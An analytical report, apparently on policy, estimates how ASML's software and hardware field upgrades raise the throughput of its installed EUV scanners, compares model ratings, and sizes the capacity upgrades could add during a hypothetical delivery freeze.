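The largest change in recent years is ASML's shift toward delivering upgrades through software. Dassen said in ASML's July 2026 results video that "a lot of the upgrade business is software led" and takes little machine time. He did not separate EUV from DUV, so the share of EUV upgrades that are software led is unknown. The 3800E's throughput increase from 220 to 230 wph seems to be an EUV example. ASML made it available to all owners at once, and longform.social quotes a remark from the April call that such upgrades usually need only "a software switch and some qualification".

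Software can make a scanner faster if the original settings left some of the hardware's capability unused. Engineers may set cautious limits on laser power or acceleration when a model is new, then relax them once they have enough reliability data. For instance, ASML ran the 3800E's top module through more than 50 million cycles at the higher acceleration before the first unit shipped. A scanner that passes such tests with margin can later run closer to its limits without new parts.

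Better control can also provide more usable light. If the 3800E holds 10% of its source power in reserve for dose control, as the older 250 W source did, halving the reserve would provide 5.6% more usable power. With a 500 W source and the overhead estimated earlier, throughput would rise from 220 to about 226 wph. Better control of the plasma could raise throughput further by increasing the conversion efficiency.

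Scheduling is the third possibility. Going from 220 to 230 wph saves 0.7 seconds per wafer, or 7.5 milliseconds on each of the 95 moves between fields. Software might save that much by smoothing the stage's path or by starting some steps before others have finished. ASML has not explained how it achieved the increase, and it may have combined several such changes.

These software gains are limited by the hardware, including the collector's reflectivity and the laser amplifier's maximum power. "Software-led" packages may also include some new parts. Still, part of the capacity that ASML sells as an upgrade is evidently already in the delivered machine, and enabling it may not require a shipment.

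### Downtime and requalification

Hardware upgrades take longer, but ASML does not publish installation times for its productivity packages. Collector swaps offer a rough comparison for work inside the source. Fomenkov gives swap times of 120 hours on the NXE:3300B, 50 on the 3350B, 28 on the 3400B and under 8 with the modular vessel. The times for the 3400 models include diagnosis, access and recovery as well as the replacement. Changing several parts at once would presumably take longer than changing one.

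After an upgrade, the fab has to check that the scanner still prints correctly. Even a software switch needs some qualification, because a change in speed or source power can affect dose, overlay and mirror heating, and product wafers may reveal problems that a standard test does not. Fomenkov's availability data for the 3400B leave out upgrades, so the time this takes is easy to miss in published figures.

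The output lost while installing an upgrade is usually small compared with the gain. If a scanner stands idle for a week and comes back 15% faster, it makes up the lost wafers in about 47 days. If the 3800E upgrade to 230 wph took eight hours, the scanner would make up the lost output in just over a week. Downtime therefore affects when a fab installs an upgrade more than whether the upgrade is worthwhile.

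In the July call, the analyst Mehdi Hosseini suggested that customers might rather buy a new machine than interrupt production on a successful node. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, answered that they wanted both new machines and upgrades. New scanners were going to the 2 nm node and would later go to 1.4 nm, while many upgrades would go to scanners on earlier nodes. Fouquet had said earlier in the call that AI chips were among the products driving demand for that older capacity.

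### Designing scanners for later upgrades

ASML plans for upgrades when it designs a scanner. *Business model and capital allocation strategy* (Dassen, 2024), presented at ASML's investor day, lists "design for extendibility, enabling performance upgrades in the field" as a source of growth. Fouquet said in July 2026 that ASML was developing upgrades for every version of its low-NA EUV scanners and planned more for 2027 and 2028. By October, it was developing them "very aggressively", according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

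The 3800E shares modules with the high-NA EXE machines, which may help with field upgrades because an improvement made for one family could serve the other. ASML said it shared the modules to reduce the risk of introducing new machines and to make the platform more mature. It did not give retrofitting older scanners as a reason, and the 3400 and 3600 models came before the common lower section.

The 3800E is therefore better placed than earlier models to benefit from later designs. Hosseini described the 3800E and the coming 3800F as having similar base systems. Fouquet did not dispute this, and added that a chipmaker could use the two side by side and see no difference in imaging or overlay, only in speed. If that is right, optical differences would matter much less between a 3800E and a 3800F than between a 3600D and a 3800E. ASML has not announced a conversion from the 3800E to the 3800F,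 but it would probably be easier than any earlier NXE conversion that involved a new lower section or new optics.

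## Published specifications for each model and upgrade package

ASML has published throughput figures for upgrades to the NXE:3400B, NXE:3400C and NXE:3800E, mostly on roadmap slides its engineers show at conferences. The largest packages for the two 3400 models raise each model's rated throughput at 30 mJ/cm² to at least that of the next model. No upgrade figure is public for the NXE:3600D.

### What a rating guarantees

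A throughput specification is the minimum speed that ASML promises a scanner will reach in an acceptance test, under favourable conditions that ASML chooses. For instance, the NXE:3800E has to reach 220 wph with a clean collector, according to Maas and colleagues, but the collector gets dirty in a fab. Based on the earlier estimates of overhead, a 10% loss of light would slow a 3800E from 220 to about 209 wph, a drop roughly equal to the speed its latest upgrade adds.

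Some fabs also use a pellicle, which the test may leave out. Yen (2018), in *Continued Scaling in Semiconductor Manufacturing with EUV Lithography*, gives 125 wph as the NXE:3400B's speed without a pellicle, and reports that a 3400B running at 140 wph without one slowed to 116 wph with one. ASML calculated that a second membrane, between the optics and the wafer, would have reduced this to a little over 100 wph. That probably explains why the 100 wph that CDRinfo reported was lower than the formula predicted.

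A scanner can also be faster than its rating. *High NA EUV* (van Schoot, 2022) gives 178 wph for an NXE:3600D in ASML's factory, at the dose for which the specification is 160 wph. When a package raises the specification, some of the increase may therefore be speed the scanner already had, and a scanner that already runs at 170 wph has less to gain from the package than one that runs at 160 wph.

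To pass acceptance, the 3800E has to reach its target speed, meet its overlay specification, and keep the width of its printed lines uniform to within 0.7 nm across the wafer. ASML therefore cannot raise the speed rating by running the machine faster if it then misses the accuracy targets.

ASML often changes a model's rating before the model ships. In 2018 it planned the NXE:3400C for 155 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm², but it sold the machine with a rating of 170. Its roadmaps also mix released products with ones still in development or definition, so a package may appear before customers can buy it.

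### The packages and their models

The 2023 roadmap from Maas and colleagues lists rated throughput at 30 mJ/cm² as 112 wafers per hour (wph) for the NXE:3400B, 135 for the 3400C, 160 for the 3600D and 220 for the 3800E. It also lists upgrade packages that raise throughput to 137, 145 and 160 wph.

Matching these packages to models takes some inference. The 145 wph package is for the 3400C, because van Schoot's 2022 roadmap lists a throughput upgrade to 145 wph for that model. The 137 wph package is almost certainly for the 3400B, since it would add only 2 wph to a 3400C. The 160 wph package is most likely a second, larger upgrade for the 3400C, because the 3600D already has that rating and a 3400B would have to become 43% faster to reach it.

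The table also includes figures at 20 mJ/cm² from older roadmaps, and recent ones from ASML (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The "gap closed" column shows the gain divided by the difference between the model's rating and the next model's at the same dose.

| Dose (mJ/cm²) | Model | Rating before upgrade (wph) | Rating after upgrade (wph) | Gain (wph) | Gain (%) | Gap closed | Source and date |
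|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3400B | 125 | 145 | 20 | 16% | 44% | Yen, 2018 |
| 20 | 3400B | 125 | 155 | 30 | 24% | 67% | SemiWiki, 2019 |
| 20 | 3400C | 170 | 185 | 15 | 9% | 150% | SemiWiki, 2019 |
| 20 | 3600D | 180 | None published | – | – | – | van Schoot, 2022 |
| 30 | 3400B | 112 | 137 | 25 | 22% | 109% | Maas and colleagues, 2023 |
| 30 | 3400C | 135 | 145 | 10 | 7% | 40% | van Schoot, 2022 |
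| 30 | 3400C | 135 | 160 | 25 | 19% | 100% | Maas and colleagues, 2023 |
| 30 | 3600D | 160 | None published | – | – | – | Tom's Hardware, 2026 |
| 30 | 3800E (early units) | 195 | 220 | 25 | 13% | 38% | van Schoot, 2022 |
| 30 | 3800E | 220 | 230 | 10 | 5% | 25% | ASML, April 2026 |
| 30 | 3800F (ships from 2027) | 260 | None published | – | – | – | ASML, April 2026 |

The gains from packages for the same model may not add together. For example, the two for the 3400B at 20 mJ/cm² may be one package whose throughput target ASML raised. CDRinfo reported in 2018 that ASML planned the 145 wph version for mid-2019, and by 2019 ASML's presentations listed 155 wph.

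### The NXE:3400B

The 3400B's two starting ratings, 125 wph at 20 mJ/cm² and 112 wph at 30 mJ/cm², probably do not describe the same machine. If the 3400B has the 10.2 seconds of overhead estimated for the 3400C, a scanner that runs at 125 wph at 20 mJ/cm² would run at only about 95 wph at 30 mJ/cm². A scanner that runs at 112 wph at 30 mJ/cm² would run at about 145 wph at 20 mJ/cm², which is the speed the first package was meant to provide.

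The overlay figures also suggest that the 2023 entry describes an improved machine. Yen's 2018 roadmap gives the 3400B an overlay of 2.0 nm, or 1.7 nm with a separate package, but the 2023 roadmap gives 1.5 nm. ASML may have installed the improvements in the field, built them into later units, or both.

If this is right, the 137 wph package comes on top of the earlier improvements, and the table understates how much throughput the oldest 3400Bs could gain. A 3400B that started at about 95 wph at 30 mJ/cm² and received every upgrade would have reached 137 wph, a gain of roughly 45%. ASML has not published this figure, and it depends on the formula being as accurate for the 3400B as it is for the 3400C.

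Even at the published gain of 22%, nine 3400Bs with the package would have about the same rated throughput as eleven without it. An upgraded 3400B is rated 2 wph faster than a 3400C as delivered. The 2023 roadmap lists the same overlay specification for both models, so the upgraded 3400B no longer trails the 3400C on either published measure.

### The NXE:3400C

The 185 wph that SemiWiki reported for an "improved" 3400C at 20 mJ/cm² could refer to a field upgrade or to machines that ASML built later. It may be the same improvement as the 145 wph package at 30 mJ/cm², since cutting overhead by 1.7 or 1.8 seconds per wafer would produce both figures. Extra light explains the figures less well, because it would take about 13% more light to reach 145 wph at 30 mJ/cm² but about 19% more to reach 185 wph at 20 mJ/cm². The ratings are rounded minimums, so this is only weak evidence that the package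 mainly made the mechanics faster.

The more ambitious 160 wph package would shorten the cycle from 26.7 to 22.5 seconds. ASML would have to deliver about a third more light to the wafer to do this without reducing overhead. That increase is most of the difference between the 250 W source of the 3400C's period and the roughly 350 W source of the 3600D. If the package also included the overhead savings suggested above, about 17% more light would be enough.

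A 3400C upgraded to 160 wph would match the 3600D's throughput rating but not its overlay (1.5 nm against 1.1 nm). ASML has sold speed and accuracy upgrades separately, as with the 3400B's overlay package, but neither the 2022 nor the 2023 roadmap lists an overlay package for the 3400C. A fab could run the upgraded 3400C at the 3600D's speed only on layers that tolerate the looser overlay.

The 3600D would probably still expose more wafers per day. SemiWiki reported in 2022 that it was available about 93% of the time, compared with a little under 90% for EUV scanners in general. At the same hourly speed, that difference would raise daily output by at least 3%.

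The 3600D's speed advantage over the 3400C is much smaller at 20 mJ/cm². Van Schoot gives 180 wph for 3600Ds at customers' sites at this dose, 6% more than an unmodified 3400C. If the 185 wph figure describes a field upgrade, an upgraded 3400C would be slightly faster than those 3600Ds.

### The missing figure for the NXE:3600D

The 3600D is the only model in volume production for which the size of the upgrade is unknown. The 2022 and 2023 roadmaps give it a single throughput rating of 160 wph. The 2023 edition also lists an alignment option, apparently for this model, but that would improve overlay rather than speed. The 2026 roadmap that Tom's Hardware reproduces still lists at least 160 wph and no upgraded figure.

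ASML appears to offer upgrades for all its EUV and immersion DUV models, according to the summary in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July 2026 investor call. In its prepared remarks for the call, ASML (2026) reported strong demand for productivity upgrades but gave no wafers-per-hour figure for any of them.

The missing number matters because the step from the 3600D to the 3800E is the largest between neighbouring models in the table. At 30 mJ/cm², rated throughput rises by 21% from the 3400B to the 3400C, 19% from the 3400C to the 3600D, 38% from the 3600D to the 3800E, and 18% from the 3800E to the 3800F. A package could therefore raise the 3600D's throughput substantially and still leave it far below the 3800E's.

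The other packages suggest a rough range for a 3600D upgrade. A gain of 19% to 22%, as with the largest packages for the 3400C and 3400B, would raise its rating to 190–195 wph and close between half and three fifths of the gap to a 3800E at 220 wph. A gain of about 5%, as in the 3800E's latest upgrade, would raise it only to 167 wph. ASML has demonstrated 185 wph on a 3600D, which is closer to the high estimate, but a result on one machine does not guarantee that every owner could reach that speed.

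The 3600D's rating of 180 wph at 20 mJ/cm² is also puzzling. Fitting the formula to that rating and to 160 wph at 30 mJ/cm² gives 15 seconds of overhead, which is hard to believe for a machine with faster mechanics than the 3400C. With 10 seconds of overhead, the source would provide enough light for about 196 wph at 20 mJ/cm². Either the stages cannot scan that fast or ASML set the rating cautiously.

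In the demonstration, the test machine ran at 185 wph while delivering 30 mJ/cm², which makes a hard mechanical limit at 180 wph less likely. Unless ASML had modified its stages, the machine could presumably have run at least as fast at 20 mJ/cm². Part of an upgrade for the 3600D might therefore be relaxing a limit that ASML set when the model was new. Whatever the cause, the formula cannot reliably convert this model's ratings between the two doses.

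### The NXE:3800E and the NXE:3800F

ASML designed the 3800E's first upgrade before the machine shipped. The 2022 roadmap lists more than 195 wph at delivery and 220 wph with a throughput upgrade. By mid-2025, ASML had brought most of the installed machines up to full specification. The second upgrade raises throughput to 230 wph. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* calls it PEP-E and says that overlay stays similar. The article presents it as a new machine, but ASML described it as an upgrade for existing systems.

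The step from 220 to 230 wph is the smallest percentage gain in the table. But the two upgrades together add 35 wph, or 18%, to an early 3800E, which is close to the gain from the 3400C's larger package.

When ASML announced the upgrade that takes the 3800E from 220 to 230 wph, it also raised the specification of the coming 3800F from 250 to 260 wph. The upgrade closes a quarter of the 40 wph gap between the 3800E and the new 3800F specification, but an upgraded 3800E is still 30 wph slower than the 3800F, as the 3800E was before the announcement. How much of a gap an upgrade closes depends partly on the rating ASML sets for the next model, and ASML can still change the 3800F's rating before it ships.

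Overlay is less of an obstacle between the 3800E and the 3800F than between the 3400C and the 3600D. Tom's Hardware gives the 3800F an overlay of 0.9 nm or better, the same as the 3800E's, so a package that only raised speed could in principle bring a 3800E up to the 3800F's published throughput and overlay. The 3800F seems to have replaced the NXE:4000F, which the 2023 roadmap listed as the model after the 3800E, with 250 wph and an overlay below 0.8 nm.

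Going from 230 to 260 wph would mean saving another 1.8 seconds per wafer. Based on the earlier estimates of the 3800E's overhead, doing this with light alone would take roughly 25% to 40% more light, and the stages would have to scan correspondingly faster. ASML has not published an upgrade package of that size for the 3800E. The 2026 roadmap schedules the NXE:4200G for 2030 or 2031, with at least 300 wph and an overlay requirement that tightens again, to 0.8 nm or better.

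## Measured results on installed scanners, including the NXE:3800E upgrade campaign

The best-documented case of ASML speeding up scanners in customers' fabs is its 2025 campaign to raise the NXE:3800E from 195 to 220 wafers per hour (wph). ASML has also published a fast test run on an NXE:3600D and several years of output records from fabs. These show how real scanners compare with their ratings, but they are weaker evidence about field upgrades because most of the gains could have other causes.

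### 185 wafers per hour on an NXE:3600D

The 185 wph run on an NXE:3600D with a more reflective collector took place at ASML in the last quarter of 2022. Maas and colleagues do not say how many machines were tested. ASML probably used only one, and may well have chosen a good one.

The new collector may account for only a small part of the 25 wph by which this run beat the specification. Van Schoot's 2022 slides already gave 178 wph for a 3600D in ASML's factory. If that machine had the standard collector, the new one added 7 wph, which takes about 7–8% more light. This comparison is rough because the two runs may have used different machines.

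ASML has not published an upgrade package with a 185 wph rating, so it is unclear whether the collector became a product for the 3600D. Customers may have received it in another form. Hummler lists an improved collector design among the changes that made the 3800E's source more powerful.

### Record days and ordinary days

A scanner running at 160 wph without stopping would expose 3,840 wafers in 24 hours. The best day that Maas and colleagues report is a little over 3,000 wafers, or 78% of that maximum. An NXE:3600D first achieved this in February 2022, and in June 2022 a 3600D averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day (76%) for a week. Peak daily output had roughly tripled since April 2016, when ASML reported just over 1,000 wafers a day on customers' NXE:3300Bs.

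Downtime explains part of the gap. At the 93% availability that SemiWiki gives for the 3600D, the maximum falls from 3,840 wafers a day to about 3,570. A higher dose could explain the rest. Assuming 10 seconds of overhead per wafer, a 3600D available for 93% of the day would expose 3,000 wafers at a dose of about 40 mJ/cm². If the scanner ran all day without stopping, as it may have on a record day, 3,000 wafers would imply a dose of about 45 mJ/cm². Waiting for wafers or running with a dirty collector would also reduce output. ASML does not give the dose or the layer for either record.

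Most scanners expose far fewer wafers than this. The table shows average output, estimated from the cumulative totals in Maas and colleagues. The number of scanners is the total number of NXE:3400s and 3600Ds that ASML had shipped, averaged over the year.

| Year | Wafers exposed (millions) | Average number of scanners | Wafers per scanner per day | Scanners above 0.5 million wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
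| 2019 | 6 | 39 | 430 | 0 |
| 2020 | 16 | 66 | 670 | 1 |
| 2021 | 33 | 104 | 870 | 15 |
| 2022 | 52 | 151 | 940 | 51 |

These averages are probably too low, because each scanner is counted from the day it ships, even though installation takes months. The wafer totals may also include older models, which would raise the averages. Chen gives a higher figure of about 11 million wafers on 92 to 102 scanners in the second quarter of 2021, or about 1,250 per scanner per day. That would be a third of the year's wafers in one quarter, so the figure may come from a misread chart.

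A scanner has to average 1,370 wafers a day to pass half a million in a year. The 51 scanners that did so in 2022 exposed at least 25.5 million wafers, about half of the total, so the others averaged at most about 730 a day. Many of the others were probably new, assigned to development work, or short of wafers. The difference between busy and less busy scanners is much larger than the gain from any published upgrade, so a fab with idle scanners could add more output by using them fully than by upgrading them.

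### How much came from faster scanners

ASML attributes the rise in daily output to faster scanners, more mature machines, and customers' improvements to their own processes and operations. It does not say how much each contributed.

The faster model seems to explain most of the increase in record daily output. Chen gives 2,500 wafers as the peak daily output in 2021. An NXE:3400C probably set that record, because ASML introduced the 3600D only that year. If so, it reached 77% of the 3,240 wafers it would process in 24 hours at its rated 135 wph, almost the same share as the 3600D's 78%. The record rose by 20% and the rated throughput by 19%. This comparison is between two models, however, and a field upgrade with the same rated gain might raise daily output by more or less.

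Average output per scanner rose by about 40% between 2020 and 2022. Replacing every 3400B with a 3600D would have raised rated throughput by 43%, but the 85 scanners that ASML had shipped by the end of 2020, nearly all of them 3400s, still made up more than half of the average fleet in 2022. Upgrades to those machines probably contributed to the increase, along with better availability and busier fabs.

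Public data cannot separate these causes. A fair test would compare upgraded scanners with similar ones without the upgrade, printing the same layers over the same period, but ASML has not published one. Ordinary differences between scanners could easily hide an upgrade's effect or be mistaken for it. In mid-2021, for instance, availability ranged from 75% to 95%, according to Chen. Going from the bottom of that range to the top would raise a scanner's output by 27%, more than the 22% that the 3400B's largest published package adds to its rated throughput at 30 mJ/cm².

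### The NXE:3800E campaign

ASML delivered the first NXE:3800E to a chip fab in March 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*, it could process more than 195 wafers per hour (wph), and ASML promised 220 wph through a later upgrade. Van Gerven gives 220 wph for the same delivery, apparently quoting the final specification. Tom's Hardware also gives an overlay of less than 1.1 nm, while van Gerven gives 0.9 nm, so the first machines may have been less accurate as well as slower than the final specification.

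In October 2024, ASML (2024) announced that a 3800E in its factory had reached 220 wafers per hour with record overlay, and that upgrades would start at the beginning of 2025. In January, ASML (2025) said they would start in the first half of the year. It upgraded the first scanner at a customer's site in the first quarter, according to its results video. ASML (2025) told investors that by April all new 3800Es were leaving the factory at full specification.

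Fouquet said on the July 2025 investor call that ASML had completed most of the upgrades (ASML, 2025). In the accompanying video, ASML expected to finish the rest by the end of the year. ASML's *Financial performance*, from its 2025 annual report, mentions "a significant number" of 3800E upgrades but does not confirm that the campaign was finished.

Customers waited about a year between the first delivery and the first field upgrade, but most of the slower machines received the upgrade within the next six months. The upgrade raised their rated throughput by 13% without the delivery of another scanner.

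#### How many scanners

ASML has not published the number of upgraded machines. It recorded sales of 42 NXE scanners in 2024, but some of these were 3600Ds. It shipped 3800Es to multiple customers that year, according to ASML's *2024 Financial performance section*, and they made up most of its planned EUV shipments in the fourth quarter. Dassen said in July 2025 that some of that year's machines had also shipped in the slower configuration. The number of upgraded machines is therefore probably in the tens and unlikely to be much above 40.

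If ASML upgraded 30 scanners, it added 750 wph of rated throughput, as much as three or four new 3800Es at full specification.

#### What ASML changed

ASML has not published a list of the upgrade work, but a rise in source power from the planned 400 W to the 500 W reached in tests could explain the whole gain from 195 to 220 wph. That gain shortens the cycle from 18.5 to 16.4 seconds per wafer. If the extra power accounts for all of it, exposure took about 10.5 seconds before the upgrade and overhead takes about 8.0 seconds. This overhead is close to the earlier estimate of 7.6 seconds for a 3800E with a 500 W source, which came from different figures.

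The match is encouraging, but both calculations use rounded source powers, and ASML could have changed the stages' settings too. It is unclear how much new hardware the upgrade needed. The first 3800Es may already have had most of the stronger source's parts and run them below their limits, in which case much of the field work would have been adjustment and requalification. If they had older parts, ASML would have had to ship and install replacements.

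A cap on upgrades would be easier to enforce if ASML had to ship parts, because customs officials could in principle look for them.

#### The revenue that moved

Dassen said on the July 2025 call that the 3800E upgrades had shifted revenue from system sales to the installed-base business. ASML then expected EUV revenue to grow by about 30% that year, instead of the roughly 40% in an analyst's question, and he attributed the 10-point difference to the upgrades. EUV system sales were €8.3 billion in 2024, so 10 points would be about €0.8 billion, but he was speaking loosely and the true amount could be quite different. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the upgrades helped push second-quarter revenue above analysts' expectations.

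Spread over 30 to 40 scanners, the estimated €0.8 billion works out at €20–27 million per upgrade. Tom's Hardware puts the launch price of a 3800E at about $180 million, and 13% of that, in line with the added speed, is about $23 million. The figures are therefore consistent with a few dozen upgrades priced roughly in proportion to the speed they add. Fouquet confirmed on the same call that ASML can charge more for a product when its productivity improves.

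### Evidence from customers' fabs

ASML's accounts of the campaign give the configuration of the upgraded scanners, but not how many wafers they exposed before and after the upgrade. The effect on daily output could be larger or smaller than 13%. If the gain came from source power, it would be larger on layers that need a high dose. At 60 mJ/cm², throughput would rise from about 124 to 145 wph, or 17%, based on the figures above. But if another step in the fab is the bottleneck, a faster scanner will be idle more of the time and output won't increase.

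Payments from customers offer some indirect evidence. In April 2025, ASML attributed its high first-quarter margin partly to "achieving customer productivity milestones on already installed EUV systems". Dassen explained that ASML had met targets set for particular customers and received a reward. Customers presumably check the results on their own machines before paying, so this is better evidence than a demonstration in ASML's factory.

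ASML did not disclose which targets earned the customers' payments. They may have concerned availability or daily output on any EUV model. Fouquet linked the first 3800E upgrade to the first-quarter margin, but ASML had also forecast revenue from EUV performance milestones for the last quarter of 2024, before it had upgraded any 3800E in the field to 220 wph. At least some of the payments must therefore have been for other improvements.

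There is less information about the later upgrade to 230 wph, which ASML made available to all 3800E owners in April 2026 (ASML, 2026). In a video that month, Fouquet said customers were "very happy to be able to get more wafers out on any tool", but he did not say how many had installed the upgrade (ASML, 2026).

Upgrade sales have been strong since then. ASML (2026) reported that second-quarter installed-base revenue was almost €300 million above its forecast, mainly because of additional upgrades. In October, Fouquet called the upgrade business surprisingly strong again, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). These statements cover all of ASML's machines, including DUV, so they don't show how many 3800Es now run at 230 wph. Most owners would have good reason to install the 230 wph upgrade if, as ASML's description suggests, it needs only a software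 change and some qualification.

The chipmakers could settle many of these questions, but they have commercial reasons to keep the output of individual scanners private. ASML has recently publicized customer results mostly for its high-NA machines. In July 2026, ASML and Intel announced that Intel had processed more than a million wafers on high-NA scanners, and that throughput and availability were meeting Intel's expectations. They did not give a figure for wafers per hour.

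In February 2025, Intel reported exposing more than 30,000 wafers on high-NA equipment in one quarter, or about 330 a day. The 2023 roadmap rates the first high-NA model at 150 wph, so a single machine could in theory have exposed a day's total in little more than two hours. Intel was still developing its process and had no reason to run the equipment at full speed.

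## Sales figures and the capacity that upgrades add to a fixed fleet

ASML's accounts show that chipmakers are spending much more on their installed machines than they did two years ago, largely because of upgrades. The accounts do not show how many wafers per hour (wph) those upgrades add, but that can be estimated from the number of scanners of each model and the sizes of the upgrade packages. If deliveries stopped at the end of 2026, upgrades could still add as much rated throughput as 3 to 34 new scanners.

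### Service and upgrade revenue

Installed Base Management sales grew by 26% in 2025, according to Dassen's annual message. ASML (2026) gives the exact figures for the first two quarters of 2026, and its October results interview gives the third-quarter figure and a forecast for the fourth. Including that forecast, sales for 2026 come to about €12.3 billion.

| Period | Installed Base Management sales (€ billion) | Share of ASML's total sales |
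|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.5 | 23% |
| 2025 | 8.2 | 25% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.5 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.8 | 30% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.3 | 28% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 3.7 | about 25% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 12.3 | about 28% |

The third-quarter figure was about two thirds higher than the €1.96 billion that ASML (2025) reported a year earlier, and €400 million above the company's forecast. In July, ASML expected these sales to grow by more than 30% in 2026. By October it expected around 50%, which adds about €1.6 billion to the forecast. Dassen said upgrades were the main reason for both the strong third quarter and the higher forecast for the fourth.

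These sales include maintenance as well as upgrades, and DUV machines as well as EUV scanners, and ASML's quarterly results for 2026 do not break them down either way. Dassen gives three reasons for the growth in 2025: a larger installed base, heavier use of the machines by some customers, and more NXE field upgrades. The first two would have increased service revenue even if nobody had bought an upgrade.

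The sales figures still give a rough minimum for upgrade sales in 2026. The 3800E campaign accounted for perhaps €0.8 billion of the 2025 total, so service brought in at most €7.4 billion that year. The number of low-NA EUV scanners grew by about 20% in 2026, according to the estimate below. If service revenue grew at the same rate, it reached at most €8.9 billion, which leaves at least €3.4 billion for upgrades of all kinds. If it grew by 30%, the minimum for upgrades would be about €2.6 billion. The true figure is probably higher, because ASML also sold other upgrades in 2025.

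It is unclear how much of this was for EUV. AlphaSense's summary of the October investor call reports strong demand for productivity upgrades on both EUV and DUV machines but gives no amounts.

Profit margins are weak evidence of what ASML is selling. Its gross margin in the second quarter was above forecast, primarily because of what Dassen called "very high margin components" of the installed-base business. Upgrades that are mostly software would fit, since they cost little to supply. But ASML sets prices according to the value to the customer, so a hardware upgrade could also be very profitable when capacity is scarce.

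Revenue will become a less reliable guide to added capacity over the next few years. ASML has agreed price increases with its main customers that will start to show in 2027 and take full effect from 2028. Upgrade prices will follow the same pattern, according to AlphaSense. Upgrade sales could then rise without customers getting any more wafers per hour.

### Why chipmakers buy upgrades

Chipmakers buy upgrades mainly because they quickly add capacity in a fab that is already full. A new scanner needs clean-room space, and building a new fab takes years. Dassen said in ASML's October interview that an upgrade provides "pretty fast incremental capacity" within the customer's existing footprint.

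New scanners are also hard to get. By July, ASML had nearly all the low-NA orders it needed to fill its planned 2027 output, and by October some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, trend.at reported. So a chipmaker that orders a scanner now may have to wait until 2028 or later. Fouquet said in the October interview that customers expected their own supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028. Extra wafers before then are therefore especially valuable to them.

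The lack of clean-room space may matter less than the wait for new scanners. According to AlphaSense, ASML does not see clean-room constraints as a major limit on demand for its machines. Older fabs could still be full, because customers can put new scanners in new buildings. Tammy Qiu, an analyst on ASML's July call, expected more clean-room space to open in 2027 and 2028. Some customers might then prefer new machines to upgrades. Dassen described upgrades as the "swing factor" in ASML's profit margin for 2027.

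So far, upgrades have not replaced purchases of new scanners. Fouquet said on the July call that customers want both. Many of the upgrades go to nodes older than 2 nm, which makes them directly relevant to AI chips, since Fouquet said chipmakers were still expanding 3 nm capacity for the latest AI accelerators and 5 and 4 nm capacity for other chips that AI products need.

Customers have also asked ASML to speed up its upgrade programme and create new products. If a freeze on deliveries left upgrades unrestricted, this demand would presumably grow, because chipmakers could no longer add capacity by buying new scanners.

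### Why 30% more scanners means 45% more capacity

ASML plans to ship about 85 low-NA scanners in 2027, up from about 65 in 2026. That is 30% more machines, but Dassen said on the July call that it would mean roughly 45% more wafer capacity. The difference comes from newer models. Shipments in 2026 include some 3600Ds, while those in 2027 will be almost entirely 3800Es, with a smaller number of 3800Fs.

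The two percentages imply that the average new scanner will be 11% to 12% faster in 2027 than in 2026. Even if ASML shipped only 65 scanners again, they would therefore add 11% to 12% more capacity than the 2026 shipments.

The 45% excludes field upgrades. Dassen mentioned them separately as a way for customers to get "another significant uptick" from their installed machines, but gave no figure.

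ASML's past plans are a reason for some caution about the forecasts. In 2023, Maas and colleagues wrote that ASML planned to ship 90 NXE scanners a year by 2025–2026. It shipped 44 in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026.

### How many scanners of each model

ASML does not publish the number of scanners in use by model, but shipment figures allow an estimate. Maas and colleagues count 190 NXE:3400s and 3600Ds shipped by the end of March 2023. ASML recorded sales of 42 NXE scanners in 2024, and AlphaSense gives 44 low-NA shipments for 2025 and roughly 65 for 2026.

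The main gap in the sales figures is the last three quarters of 2023. ASML shipped 9 scanners in the first quarter of 2022 and 54 in that full year. It also shipped 9 in the first quarter of 2023. It sold fewer than 54 in 2024, so the table uses an assumed figure of 50 for 2023. An error of five scanners would change the total by little more than 1%.

| Year | Scanners | 3400B | 3400C | 3600D | 3800E |
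|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | 53 | 45 | 8 | – | – |
| 2020 | 32 | – | 32 | – | – |
| 2021 | 42 | – | 20 | 22 | – |
| 2022 | 54 | – | – | 54 | – |
| 2023 | 50 | – | – | 50 | – |
| 2024 | 42 | – | – | 21 | 21 |
| 2025 | 44 | – | – | 14 | 30 |
| 2026 | 65 | – | – | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 382 | 45 | 60 | 176 | 101 |

The split by model is less certain than the yearly totals. The split up to 2019 comes from WikiChip's counts, which add up to one scanner more than ASML's total. For 2021 and 2024, when ASML was introducing a new model, the table divides each year's scanners about equally between the old and new models.

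The figure of 15 3600Ds in 2026 comes from Dassen's two percentages. If about a sixth of the scanners shipped in 2027 are 3800Fs, that year's shipments will have an average rating of 235 wph, which implies an average of about 211 wph for 2026. According to the July call, all 3800Es shipped in the second half of 2026 have the 230 wph configuration. If that covers 30 of the year's 50 3800Es, the 3800Es average 226 wph, and adding about 15 3600Ds at 160 wph lowers the overall average to 211. Dassen said the 45% was approximate, so the number of 3600Ds could easily be 10 or 20. For 2025, the table uses an assumed share of 3600Ds between those of 2024 and 2026.

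The estimate leaves out high-NA scanners and the few NXE models older than the 3400B. It also assumes that no scanner has been retired, which seems reasonable because ASML's *Strategic report* states that about 95% of the systems the company has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. But some of the scanners are probably in research centres, and those shipped in late 2026 may not be running yet.

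The 382 scanners have a combined throughput of about 64,000 wph at 30 mJ/cm². This total uses each scanner's rating when delivered, except for the early 3800Es, where it uses the rating after the 2025 campaign. The scanners shipped in 2026 account for about 13,700 wph of the total.

### What upgrades would add during a freeze

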